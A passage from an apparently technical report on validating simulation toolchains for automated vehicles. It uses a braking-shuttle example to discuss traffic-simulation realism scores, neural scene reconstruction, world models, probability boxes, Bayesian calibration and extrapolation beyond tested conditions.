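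Reactive road users follow hand-written rules or a model learned from recordings. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced a public competition for learned models, run by the driverless-car company Waymo. The competition requires simulated road users to respond to anything the vehicle under test might do. It defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so a simulator in which every road user always does the most likely thing would score badly.

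*ECoSim* (2026) and *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describe how the scoring works. Starting from a recorded scene, the simulator generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 road users. For each of nine features, such as the distance to the nearest object or to the edge of the road, the scorer makes a histogram of the simulated values, finds the probability p that it gives to what really happened, and calculates a penalty of −ln p. If the simulated pedestrian walks at about the same speed as the real one in 24 of the 32 versions, p is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.29. If this happens in only two versions, p is 0.06 and the penalty is 2.8.

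The scorer combines the features into a realism score from 0 to 1. SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator, scored 0.653 under the 2024 rules, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The best learned models scored higher, but SUMO needs less computing and its rules are easier to inspect.

A high score gives only limited support to the shuttle's claim. The score measures similarity to what people did in the recording, so it is little evidence of how they would respond to a manoeuvre that nobody recorded. It also averages over ordinary traffic, where people rarely step out without looking. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) is closer to what a braking test needs, as it compares times to collision, strongest accelerations and relative speeds for 1,715 simulated vehicles with the recorded values.

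Older evaluations measure the distance between predicted and recorded positions. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) finds that these errors correlate poorly with closed-loop quality. It also finds that researchers disagree about what "realistic" traffic means. Some want to match traffic statistics, some want plausible reactions to any manoeuvre, and others want to reproduce the recordings or the way human drivers think. A developer should state which of these the intended use requires.

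### Rebuilding streets from recordings

Neural reconstruction turns recordings of a real street into a simulated one. In a neural radiance field, a network learns the colour and density of every point in the scene from the recorded images, and a renderer adds these up along each pixel's line of sight. Gaussian splatting represents the street as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs, which are faster to draw. *Apollo World* (2026) describes newer methods that produce camera images and lidar data from the same blobs and separate moving objects from the background. The developer can then add a pedestrian or change the shuttle's path.

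*Cam2Sim* (2026) reconstructed a real drive in CARLA and used Gaussian splatting to make the images more realistic. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones, fell from 245.9 to 37.7 over 3,144 viewpoints. All the viewpoints lay on the replayed path, so the result does not show how the images would look from elsewhere.

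When the virtual camera leaves the recorded path, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera saw, and there is no real image to compare the result with. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* tested such views by shifting the virtual camera sideways. The Fréchet distance, which needs no matching image, still tracked detection agreement in these views, so a developer could use it to estimate how far from the path the reconstruction remains usable.

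Braking in a straight line is therefore an easier case than swerving. The braking shuttle passes the same viewpoints as the recording vehicle, only at different times. The pedestrian is still a problem. Practitioners told Song and colleagues that Gaussian splatting still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape, and a person walking in a coat involves at least the first and last of these.

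### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network, trained on many recorded drives, that predicts what the sensors will show next from their earlier output and the vehicle's movement. It does not reproduce one particular street. *WorldLens* (2025) describes closed-loop tests in which the world model generates a new image after each command moves the simulated vehicle. A run ends when the vehicle reaches its destination, hits something or leaves the road.

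The model may not simulate the vehicle's motion at all. *ZYT-World* (2026) takes changes in position as input, so another model has to convert a brake command into movement. Its images provide no evidence about the shuttle's deceleration, even if they are realistic. The model may also generate images too slowly. ZYT-World produces four sets a second for seven cameras, so a shuttle moving at 8 m/s covers 2 m between sets. If a braking test needs more frequent images, the driving software would have to wait for each set.

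World models can generate events that would not happen in reality. In experiments with robot arms, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. A similar error in a driving test would be a pedestrian disappearing just before a collision, so that the shuttle passes a test it should have failed.

Errors can also build up, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose the model produces ten images a second and each one places the pedestrian another 2 cm too far away. After the 2.5 s that the shuttle needs to react and stop, the error is 0.5 m, a quarter of the gap, though no single image would look wrong. Developers therefore have to test runs at least as long as those they intend to use.

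Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking learned simulators from new viewpoints. They also recommend checking how other road users react, whether the simulation is consistent over time and whether its sensors agree with each other. As in any validation, the data for these checks should be separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports two checks on a driving world model. First, researchers made the simulated vehicle follow the path of a human driver through 90 recorded events. It completed all of them, so the simulator did not cause failures where the human had succeeded. Second, they regenerated real images and compared the driving software's plans for the real and regenerated versions. The planned positions four seconds ahead differed by a median of 0.15 m, and the decision to go or stop agreed in 99.0% of images.

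These results are good, but they provide little evidence about missed failures. The first check can only find false alarms. In the second, the median does not show the largest errors, and the 1% of disagreements might be concentrated in the hardest moments. The other road users were also replays. The software replanned every 0.53 s, and the shuttle would travel 4.3 m in that time, so the same set-up would be too coarse to measure a 2 m gap.

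### Comparing world-model scores with physical results

Another approach is to test several versions of the software in both the world model and reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures a world model's quality mainly by the correlation between simulated and real success rates across all versions.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) applies this idea to driving. It compares how six versions of Xiaomi's driving software rank in the world model and in real vehicles. The rankings matched for both hazardous lane changes (correlation −0.88) and late braking (−0.84). The negative signs would make sense if one score rises with better driving and the other with more errors. Six versions is a very small sample. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of strength 0.88 runs from about 0.24 to 0.99.

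Robot researchers can collect physical results more easily, because a failed grasp rarely hurts anyone. Four works from 2026 compare robot policies (the software that chooses a robot's actions) in this way: *RoboWorld*, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, *PlayWorld* and *Physical Canvas*.

| Work | Policies | Physical results | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Public ranking of robot policies | 0.989 |
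| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Several, with widely varying success rates | 20 trials per policy | 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3, on four tasks | 60 scenes per policy and task | 0.885 on average |

In *RoboWorld*, the policy reacts to the generated images in a closed loop, whereas in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives a ready-made sequence of actions. The second test therefore cannot show whether the policy would act differently in response to generated images. Both works used a language model to judge success from the videos, which adds a possible source of error. The training method also affects the correlation, which in *Physical Canvas* was only 0.602 before the researchers added information about the state of the scene to the training.

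Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies have real success rates of 20%, 40% and 60% and the world model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) were biased in this direction, making tasks look easier than they were.

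*DreamTrue* measured such a bias against a physics simulator instead of real robots. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the line fitted to the earlier model's results predicts a success rate of about 18%, while the improved model predicts about 9%. The improved model also reduced the average error across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

World models of this quality could help a developer choose which software version to test on the track, but they are much weaker evidence that the chosen version is safe. The success rates of robot policies often differ by tens of percentage points, while two good versions of the shuttle's software might both fail less than once in a thousand encounters. An error of seven percentage points would be more than 70 times that failure rate, although developers can sometimes use physical tests to correct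 a simulated estimate.

### Tracing an error from the sensor to the verdict

Whether a sensor error changes the verdict depends on how much room the shuttle has left. A developer can find the cases where the verdict changes by adding one known error at a time to the toolchain and recording the results. The developer can then repeat the most sensitive cases on the track.

Few published studies report measurements at every stage from sensor data to test verdict. In their October 2026 mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 76% tried to reduce the reality gap, while the rest only measured it. They sorted the main metrics into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies reported metrics from more than one family. Nine of these used at least three families, and three used all four. Fifty studies dealt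 with the realism of traffic, but only 12 with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

These counts do not show that the other 174 simulators were inaccurate. A study of lidar reflections may need only sensor metrics if it makes no claim about driving. A study with several kinds of metric does not necessarily show that one error caused another, and the mapping did not record how many studies showed this. The mapping also covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it probably under-represents failed attempts and companies' unpublished tests.

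Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn against treating an improvement as proof that a simulation is adequate. A new lidar model might cut the error in detection distance from 1.4 m to 0.7 m, but it would still be unfit for a scenario with a margin of only 0.5 m. It also wouldn't make simulated pedestrians react more realistically.

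## Calculating the uncertainty of a simulated result

The shuttle's simulation predicts a gap of 2.0 m. The track runs suggest a model error of 0.30 m, and the timing of the coupled programs adds a numerical allowance of 0.08 m. These three numbers are not enough to estimate how likely the shuttle is to hit the pedestrian, because the shuttle will not always detect the pedestrian at exactly 14 m, and nobody knows the shuttle's delay and deceleration precisely.

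*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) describes one method for combining all these uncertainties. Its example is a wind tunnel, but the steps are the same for a braking shuttle.

### Listing and describing the sources

The developer first lists the uncertainties in the inputs, the numerical solution and the form of the model. Roy and Oberkampf advise treating an input as uncertain unless there is strong evidence that it barely affects the quantity of interest. The developer then decides whether each uncertainty is aleatory, epistemic or a mixture, and describes it mathematically.

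| Source | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | Aleatory | Normal distribution, mean 14 m, standard deviation 0.5 m |
| Delay before braking | Epistemic | Between 0.4 and 0.6 s |
| Deceleration | Epistemic | Between 3.8 and 4.2 m/s² |
| Form of the model | Epistemic | Error of up to 0.30 m |
| Numerical solution | Epistemic | Error of up to 0.08 m |
| Speed | Assumed fixed | 8 m/s |

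Detection distance varies from one encounter to the next, so the developer describes it with a probability distribution. The developer describes the delay only with an interval, because its true value could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 s and the developer does not claim that any value in that range is more likely than another.

The type of uncertainty depends on the question. The delay of one shuttle is a single number that somebody could measure, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. Across a fleet, the delay varies between vehicles, and that variation is aleatory.

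Some inputs are uncertain both because they vary randomly and because the developer has too little data about them. For example, if the developer had only a few detection runs, it might know the mean detection distance only to within 0.2 m. It would then use a family of normal distributions, with means from 13.8 to 14.2 m.

### Propagating the inputs by nested sampling

At 8 m/s, the shuttle needs s = 8t + 32/a metres to stop, where t is the delay and a the deceleration. It hits the pedestrian if it detects them at less than that distance. For a given delay and deceleration, the collision probability is therefore

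P = Φ[(s − 14) / 0.5],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

A real toolchain has no such formula, so engineers estimate P by running the simulation many times. Nested sampling uses two loops to keep the two types of uncertainty apart:

1. In the outer loop, choose one delay and one deceleration from their intervals.
2. In the inner loop, keep those two values fixed, draw many detection distances at random and simulate the gap for each.
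3. Sort the gaps into a cumulative distribution. The share below zero is the collision probability for that delay and deceleration.
4. Return to the outer loop and choose another pair.

Five pairs give these results for the shuttle:

| Delay (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Mean gap (m) | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 3.18 | Practically 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 2.38 | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.003% |
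| 0.6 | 4.2 | 1.58 | 0.08% |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.78 | 6% |

Each row corresponds to a curve of possible gaps. If the developer plots the curves for all pairs together, the outermost curves enclose a band called a probability box, or p-box. The width of the band comes from epistemic uncertainty, and the slope of its edges comes from natural variation. In this case, the collision probability lies between almost 0 and about 6%.

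The extremes are easy to find here because a longer delay always shrinks the gap and stronger braking always increases it. In a more complicated model, the worst combination may lie somewhere inside the intervals, and the outer loop has to search for it. Roy and Oberkampf recommend trying at least three values of each epistemic input in combination with those of the others. With three values each, covering every combination takes nine outer steps for two inputs but 59,049 for ten, and each step needs its own inner loop. They acknowledge that this is impractical for more than a handful of epistemic inputs.

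The inner loop also needs enough samples. Roy and Oberkampf use 10 outer and 100 inner samples in their wind-tunnel example. With 100 inner samples, the shuttle's developer would probably see no collisions in the row where the probability is 0.08%.

The result depends on inputs that the developer assumed were fixed. If the speed control let the shuttle drift up to 8.1 m/s, the upper bound would rise from 6% to about 16%. If the mean detection distance could be as low as 13.8 m, the bound would rise to about 12%.

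A developer could avoid the outer loop by treating the delay and the deceleration as random too, with every value in each interval equally likely. The collision probability is then about 0.2%. This result looks more precise even though the developer has learned nothing new about the shuttle. The calculation averages over shuttles with different delays and decelerations, but there is only one shuttle. If its delay is 0.6 s and its deceleration is 3.8 m/s², about 6% of encounters end in a collision, which is 30 times the average.

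### Adding the model error and the numerical error

So far, the calculation assumes that the stopping model is right. Roy and Oberkampf add the model error by moving both edges of the box outward. For the shuttle, only the left edge matters. Moving it 0.30 m to the left lowers the worst-case mean gap from 0.78 m to 0.48 m and raises the upper bound on the collision probability from 6% to about 17%. The 0.08 m numerical allowance then lowers the mean gap to 0.40 m and raises the bound to about 21%. The lower bound is still practically 0.

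Some engineers combine numerical errors as if they were random, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Roy and Oberkampf reject this and add the errors directly, because numerical errors, like those of a biased instrument, are in the same direction every time. Two allowances of 0.08 m would therefore total 0.16 m, whereas the square-root method would give 0.11 m.

The 0.30 m may include uncertainty about the delay that the interval already covers. The simulated runs used to calculate the 0.30 m had a delay of about 0.5 s. A real delay of 0.54 s, which is within the interval, would alone explain a shortfall of about 0.3 m.

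Roy and Oberkampf's method can avoid this if the validation runs also use intervals for inputs that weren't measured during the physical test. The simulation then predicts a box, and only the part of the measured curve outside the box counts as model error. All five of the shuttle's measured gaps would fall well inside its box, so the model error would be zero and the upper bound would be about 8% instead of 21%.

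Roy and Oberkampf consider this extra leeway appropriate, but it means that a developer who knows less about its own track runs will find less model error. It is better to measure the delay and deceleration in every track run.

Noise in the measurements has the opposite effect. It makes the measured results more scattered than the simulated ones, and the extra scatter is wrongly attributed to the model.

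In the wind-tunnel example, a single simulation predicts an air temperature of 85.3 K, above the 80 K at which condensation can begin. When Roy and Oberkampf include all the uncertainties, the chance of the temperature falling below 80 K is between 0 and 25%. Most of the uncertainty comes from natural variation in the temperature of the air supply and from a model error of 3.27 K. Roy and Oberkampf invented the measurements, so the example shows how the procedure works but not how accurate it is. In their limited testing on other problems, model error was one of the main sources of uncertainty even for relatively accurate models.

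### Using the range in a decision

An upper bound of 21% means that the developer cannot rule out a collision probability that high with what it knows now. It does not mean that the shuttle will hit one pedestrian in five. The simulation neither supports nor refutes a claim that fewer than 1% of such encounters end in a collision.

The developer can also start from a probability and use the box to find a range of gaps. For example, according to the box, the gap that the shuttle exceeds in 95% of encounters is between −0.42 m (a collision) and 2.74 m.

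Lowering the speed from 8 to 7.5 m/s would cut the upper bound from 21% to about 0.03%, if the model error and the detection distances stayed the same. Running at the lower speed may cost less than another month of tests.

The box covers only the sources of uncertainty on the list. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m implies that the shuttle almost never first detects a pedestrian closer than 12 m. If its software missed the pedestrian for a second, as it did in the collision at Concord, in one encounter out of a hundred, even the best brakes and the shortest delay would not prevent those collisions. The lower bound would then be about 1% instead of practically 0.

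### Choosing what to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty of the result. A common version treats all inputs as random and divides up the variance of the output. The share of input xᵢ in the variance of the gap G is

Sᵢ = Var(E[G | xᵢ]) / Var(G),

where E[G | xᵢ] is the average gap for a given value of xᵢ. With uniform distributions for the delay and deceleration, detection distance accounts for 48% of the variance, the delay for 41% and the deceleration for 10%.

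This ranking is a poor guide to what to measure next. Detection distance ranks first, but its variation is natural, so more measurements would not reduce that variation. The developer would need a better sensor or better software to do that.

For epistemic inputs, it is more useful to recalculate the upper bound as if one uncertainty had disappeared:

| Assumption | Upper bound on collision probability |
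|---|---|
| Current knowledge | 21% |
| Delay known to be 0.5 s | 0.8% |
| Deceleration known to be 4.0 m/s² | 5% |
| No model error | 8% |
| No numerical error | 17% |

The developer should therefore measure the delay first. Shortening the exchange step between programs would achieve little in comparison, even though it needs no track time.

The table is based on a measured delay in the middle of its interval. If the measurement gave 0.6 s, the upper bound would stay at 21%. That result would still be useful because it would give the developer a reason to speed up the software or slow down the shuttle. The order can change after each measurement, so the developer should repeat the analysis each time.

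### Bayesian calibration and the discrepancy term

In a Bayesian analysis, the developer describes its initial knowledge of each unknown with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with every measurement to get a new distribution, called the posterior. An interval, by contrast, stays the same until someone narrows it.

Like any calibration, this can give the parameters false values that compensate for an error in the model. In *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001), the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan addressed this by adding a separate term for the model's own error. In a simplified form, their equation is

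y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here y is the measured gap in conditions x, such as a particular speed. The simulated gap is η, which depends on unknown parameters θ, such as the delay. The discrepancy δ is the error the model would have even with the true parameters, and ε is measurement noise. The prior for δ is usually a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to smooth curves without fixing their shape in advance. The developer estimates θ and δ together from the measurements, then predicts the real gap by adding the estimated discrepancy to the simulated gap.

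θ and δ are hard to tell apart. The shuttle's measured gaps are on average 0.30 m smaller than the simulated ones. Suppose that before the tests the developer gave the delay a standard deviation of 0.05 s, equivalent to 0.40 m at 8 m/s, and the discrepancy a standard deviation of 0.20 m. If both priors are normal and the developer ignores noise and the uncertainty in deceleration, Bayes' rule divides the 0.30 m in proportion to the variances, 0.16 to 0.04, attributing 0.24 m to a longer delay and 0.06 m to the discrepancy. With the same measurements, changing only the discrepancy's prior standard deviation to 0.40 m would change the split to 0.15 m each.

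Testing at more speeds does not necessarily solve the problem. An extra delay of 0.04 s shortens the gap by 0.04v at every speed v, and a flexible discrepancy term can produce exactly the same effect by taking the form δ(v) = −0.04v. Even unlimited measurements of the gap could not distinguish the two explanations.

At 8 m/s, the split does not affect the predicted gap, because the two parts always add up to 0.30 m. It does matter in other conditions. At 4 m/s, for example, the total would be 0.15 m if all of it came from a longer delay, but still 0.30 m if all of it came from a constant model error.

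The developer can separate the delay from the model error by measuring something other than the gap, such as the time between detection and the rise in brake pressure. The developer can also calibrate without a discrepancy term and estimate the model error afterwards from separate validation runs, but the estimated delay will then absorb some of the model error in the calibration data.

### Probability boxes or a fully Bayesian treatment?

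Supporters of p-boxes argue that a result should include a probability only if the evidence supports one. The developer knows only that the delay is between 0.4 and 0.6 s. Treating all values in that interval as equally likely gives a collision probability of about 0.2%. Spreading the same probability over only the upper half of the interval doubles the result to about 0.4%. No measurements support either choice, and a regulator who sees only the final percentage can't tell that the developer had to choose a distribution.

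Roy and Oberkampf also object to recalibrating a model as soon as new measurements disagree with it, because the model then fits the data again and the decision maker never sees that it was wrong. They prefer to show the mismatch as extra uncertainty, especially where people could die if the prediction is wrong. This objection is weaker when the physical system has changed. Mertens and Denil, for example, re-estimate the parameters of a simulated port crane from historical data when it no longer matches the real crane, which makes sense if a part has worn.

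The best Bayesian reply is that intervals are assumptions too. An interval of 0.4 to 0.6 s implies that 0.61 s is impossible while 0.60 s is as credible as 0.50 s, which few engineers believe. Calculating the upper bound also requires assuming that every unknown takes its worst value at the same time. This is plausible with two unknowns, but with thirty the range may be too wide to help anyone decide.

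A Bayesian analysis can also show ignorance if the developer keeps the two loops and gives the outer one a probability distribution. With uniform priors, the average collision probability is still 0.2%, but the developer can report about a 5% chance that the true figure exceeds 1%. This is much more informative than the average alone, and it lets the developer weigh the expected harm against the cost of more tests. These figures still depend on the uniform priors.

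Whiting and colleagues compared the approaches on an artificial fluid-flow problem whose true answers they knew. They scored how often each method was conservative enough and how tight its ranges were. A modified version of the p-box method did well with few measurements, while the Kennedy and O'Hagan approach became attractive when there were many. This fits the arguments above, because the choice of prior matters less as measurements accumulate, but one artificial problem cannot settle the dispute.

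For the shuttle, the p-box is the safer basis for a claim about collisions because there are five track runs and nobody has tested the interval for the delay. The Bayesian calculation would be more useful for planning the next tests. A developer who submits a Bayesian result should at least show how much it changes with other reasonable priors.

### Applications to automated vehicles

The most detailed example for automated driving is the lane-keeping test in *Model Validation and Scenario Selection for Virtual-Based Homologation of Automated Vehicles* (2020), which Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues based on a United Nations regulation for steering systems. Their quantity of interest was the smallest distance between the edge of the car and the lane marking in a bend. They compared a prototype car with its simulation in 17 combinations of speed and sideways acceleration, repeating each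 at least twice.

They used the area between the simulated and measured curves, as in the shuttle example, but calculated it separately for each direction to distinguish errors that make the simulated car look too safe from those that make it look too dangerous. Errors that made it look too safe were mostly zero and never exceeded 0.04 m. Errors that made it look too dangerous were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 m, so the simulated car usually came closer to the marking than the real one.

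Riedmaier and colleagues then fitted a trend to these errors and put a 95% prediction interval around it. The interval contained the errors in the unsafe direction in 16 of the 17 cases, about what one would expect from a 95% interval. But they had fitted the trend to the same 17 errors, so this result checks the fit and does not test predictions for new measurements.

They used the trend to widen the ranges of results from 62 further simulated tests. The simulated car passed 30 and failed 32, and including the model error changed only one verdict. A bigger problem was that the simulation failed the car too often. In the 17 cases with physical tests, the real car passed 16 by their criterion, while the simulated car passed 10. Widening a range cannot remove these false alarms, because the verdict depends on the worst value in the range. The developer would have to correct the simulation or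 subtract the known bias from its results.

The analysis also did not carry uncertain vehicle parameters through the simulation, whereas the outer loop does this for the shuttle's delay. Riedmaier and colleagues suggest adding such uncertainties in future.

*Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles* (Riedmaier, Schneider et al., 2021) later tested the method more directly by comparing approval decisions for lane keeping with decisions based on the true values. The method identified a systematic error in the simulation across several scenarios. This is better evidence than the earlier check because it concerns the decision itself. However, a decision can be correct even when the predicted range is wrong. For example, if the predicted distance to the marking is 0.1 to 0.3 m and the real distance is 0.6 m, both give a pass, although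 the real distance lies outside the range.

More recent work deals with uncertainty in the sensor models. Elster (2024) studied how the uncertainty of radar measurements affects the validation of radar models, and developed a metric that separates the average error from the difference in scatter. This would help the shuttle's developer, because the two affect the simulated gaps differently. If the simulated radar detects the pedestrian 0.3 m too early on average, the whole distribution of gaps shifts. If its detections scatter too little, the average gap is right but the simulation produces too few of the late detections that lead to collisions. The developer still has to propagate either error through the simulation to find out how much it changes the gap.

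Anyone who checks predicted ranges against new measurements should report how wide the ranges are as well as how many measurements fall inside them. For the shuttle, the central 95% of the distributions in the full box runs from −0.6 m to 4.5 m. All five measured gaps, which were between 1.0 and 2.5 m, fall inside this range, but it is more than 5 m wide, and almost any shuttle that brakes at all would produce gaps within it. The same five runs were used to estimate the 0.30 m model error, so a fair test would need new runs.

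## Judging predictions outside the tested conditions

The shuttle's uncertainty calculation applies to a dry road, because the developer did all its track runs on dry asphalt. On a wet road with a deceleration of 3 m/s², the predicted gap falls from 2.0 m to −0.67 m, and the shuttle would hit the pedestrian at 2 m/s. Nobody has braked the shuttle in the rain, so the developer has to decide how far to trust this prediction.

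### How the tested conditions relate to the intended ones

Ciuffo and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the application domain lies entirely within the validation domain, the developer does not need to extrapolate. If the two overlap only partly, some results are extrapolations. This happens, for example, when a developer validates a simulation with dry track runs only, then uses it for both dry and wet roads. If the two do not overlap, every result is an extrapolation. The European guidance requires the manufacturer to declare how far it extrapolates and to state the limits beyond which the toolchain should not be trusted.

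Full overlap is hard to achieve because the tests must cover combinations of conditions. A developer that has tested an empty shuttle on a wet road and a full one on a dry road has covered both loads and both surfaces, but has not tested a full shuttle on a wet road.

Rare and dangerous cases usually lie outside the validation domain because their rarity and danger, which are the reasons for simulating them, also make them hard to measure. For example, recordings seldom show a child running out from behind a bus in heavy rain, and nobody can stage this with a real child. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) makes the general point that nobody would need a prediction if measurements of the quantity of interest were available for the conditions in question.

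### Known physics and tested submodels

Oliver and colleagues argue that engineers can justify extrapolating because many engineering models combine a very reliable theory with less reliable "embedded models". For example, the shuttle's stopping distance is calculated from its deceleration using the laws of motion, which are the same on a wet road. The deceleration itself comes from an embedded model of tyre grip, which was fitted to measurements and is less reliable.

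Under their rule, engineers may use the combined model in new conditions as long as each embedded model stays within the range in which they have calibrated and tested it. This helps because an embedded model often depends on fewer conditions than the combined model. For example, tyre grip depends on the tyre, the surface and the water, but not on whether a pedestrian is ahead. The developer can therefore measure the deceleration on an empty wet track and calculate the gap for an encounter that nobody has staged.

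The theory behind a model also has limits, and Ciuffo and colleagues recommend staying within the "domain of physical reality", where the model's laws adequately describe what happens. A grip model that assumes contact between rubber and asphalt is outside this domain once a tyre starts to float on deep water.

No equation gives the detection distance in rain, because physics can predict how raindrops scatter light but not how a neural network will respond to the resulting image. To show that slowing down is enough, the developer needs recordings of pedestrians in real rain at known distances. At 7.1 m/s, the shuttle stops in 12 m on the wet road, which restores the 2 m gap if it still detects the pedestrian at 14 m. If rain shortens the detection distance to 11 m, the shuttle hits the pedestrian even at this speed.

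The missing data matter less for concluding that a speed is unsafe. Rain is unlikely to increase the shuttle's detection range, so a measured deceleration of 3 m/s² is enough to conclude that 8 m/s is too fast on a wet road. An extrapolation can justify restricting operation on much weaker evidence than it would need to justify permitting it.

Oliver and colleagues arrange the supporting experiments in a pyramid. The bottom level has many cheap tests, each of a single embedded model, such as a tyre on wet asphalt. Higher levels have a few expensive tests that exercise several models together, and the top level tests the complete shuttle braking for a dummy in the rain. The lower tests are better for calibration because a mismatch has fewer possible explanations. The upper tests can reveal effects that nobody thought to model, such as spray on the camera during hard braking.

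Direct inspection sometimes settles whether an assumption holds. Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, describe a Sandia project on metal fracture whose model assumed that a plate did not slip in its clamp. The team had rated this assumption as highly important and poorly validated. After several experiments, the experimenters examined the plate and concluded that it was not slipping, so the team changed the importance rating to "low".

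### Extending a trend in the model error

A developer can also measure the model error in several conditions and extend the trend. The shuttle's 0.30 m error at 8 m/s has several possible causes, and each leads to a different error at other speeds:

| Assumed cause | Error at 4 m/s | Error at 8 m/s | Error at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Longer delay | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | 0.45 m |
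| Weaker brakes | 0.08 m | 0.30 m | 0.68 m |

Oliver and colleagues therefore put the error term inside the embedded model that causes the error, rather than just correcting the final output. The laws of motion then determine how an error in deceleration affects the gap at another speed. This works only if the developer has identified the right cause, which would take enough runs at 4 m/s to tell the three patterns apart. Even a well-measured trend across speeds provides no evidence about the effect of water on the road.

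In *Computer model validation with functional output* (2007), researchers measured a model's error in one set of tests of a real vehicle. They used that error to correct predictions for the same vehicle with added mass, and put 90% tolerance bands around the corrected predictions. The uncorrected model did not predict the new run successfully. However, added mass is a modest change from the tested conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021), which covers simulations of nuclear reactor cooling, reports that such corrections can substantially improve predictions for new experiments, but calls extrapolating them beyond the calibrated range questionable.

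Many of these corrections use a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Suppose the developer has one precise error measurement, 0.30 m at 8 m/s. Before the test, it assumed an average error of zero with a standard deviation of 0.40 m, and a typical scale of 2 m/s over which errors change. With a common choice of Gaussian process, the prediction at a speed h m/s away from the test is

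expected error = 0.30 e^(−h²/8), standard deviation = 0.40 √(1 − e^(−h²/4)).

At 10 m/s, the expected error is 0.18 m with a standard deviation of 0.32 m. At 12 m/s, the expected error is 0.04 m and the standard deviation is almost 0.40 m. Far from the data, the correction disappears and the standard deviation levels off at a value the developer chose before the test.

That ceiling can be much too low. If the simulation still used the dry deceleration on the wet road, it would overstate the gap by 2.67 m, more than six times the 0.40 m. Adding uncertainty is useful for predictions slightly beyond the tested range, but it can't replace a physical effect that the model omits.

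### Can a toolchain be more credible than its parts suggest, or less?

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the credibility of a toolchain cannot be inferred from that of its submodels with existing methods. Such an inference would be useful because submodels are easier to test than whole encounters.

One reason is that individually acceptable errors add up. Suppose the simulation overstates the detection distance by 1 m, understates the delay by 0.1 s and overstates the deceleration by 0.2 m/s². With any one of these errors alone, the real shuttle would still stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian. With all three, the gap would be 13 − 4.8 − 8.42 = −0.22 m, so the shuttle would hit the pedestrian. Submodels can also interact. For example, hard braking tips the shuttle forward and changes the camera's view, which neither a brake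 test nor a test with a stationary camera would show.

Barbedienne and colleagues compare seven families of approaches on rigour, cost, scope and maturity. Most of them measure how much a part of the toolchain influences the result:

| Approach | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility frameworks, such as NASA's scale and the PCMM | Well established | Rely mostly on what teams report about their own work; designed for single models |
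| Local sensitivity analysis (small changes to each parameter) | Needs only p + 1 to 2p runs for p parameters | Valid only near the chosen operating point |
| Screening (changes to one parameter or group at a time over a wide range) | Finds influential parameters cheaply | Ranks them without measuring interactions precisely |
| Variance-based analysis | Rigorous shares of the output's variance | Needs many runs, independent parameters and a single-number output |
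| Analysis of a fast surrogate model | Cheap once the surrogate exists | Depends on the surrogate's accuracy; harder with many parameters |
| Statistical correlation between submodels' signals | Needs only one run | Can miss non-linear relationships |
| Ablation (removing a component) | Assesses whole components | Removing a submodel leaves others without inputs |

The four kinds of sensitivity analysis are also limited here because they rank individual parameters. A brake model may have thirty parameters of which two matter, and the ranking does not show how much the gap depends on the brake model as a whole. Ablation, a technique from neural-network research, tests the effect of a whole component by removing it, but this breaks the toolchain.

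Barbedienne and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a submodel with a simpler or deliberately degraded version. If the shuttle's developer replaced a brake model that builds up force over 0.3 s with one that brakes fully at once, the gap would grow by about 1.2 m, so the brake model matters. There is no established procedure for this yet. It would also show only how much a submodel matters, not whether it is right, and they want every submodel to stay within its validated range during such analyses. None of the seven approaches can therefore replace measurements on a wet road.

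Predictions outside the tested conditions are harder to judge when a submodel comes from a supplier. Suppliers often deliver submodels in compiled form to protect their know-how, and may be unable to share test data. The developer then has to rely on the supplier's description of the tested range or run its own tests on the submodel.

Tests of submodels are still useful because, according to Ciuffo and colleagues, well-characterised submodels give more reason to trust a toolchain where whole-system tests are missing.

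### Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

A perception network can estimate its own uncertainty, and this estimate might seem to substitute for the missing equation for rain. There are three common methods of producing it.

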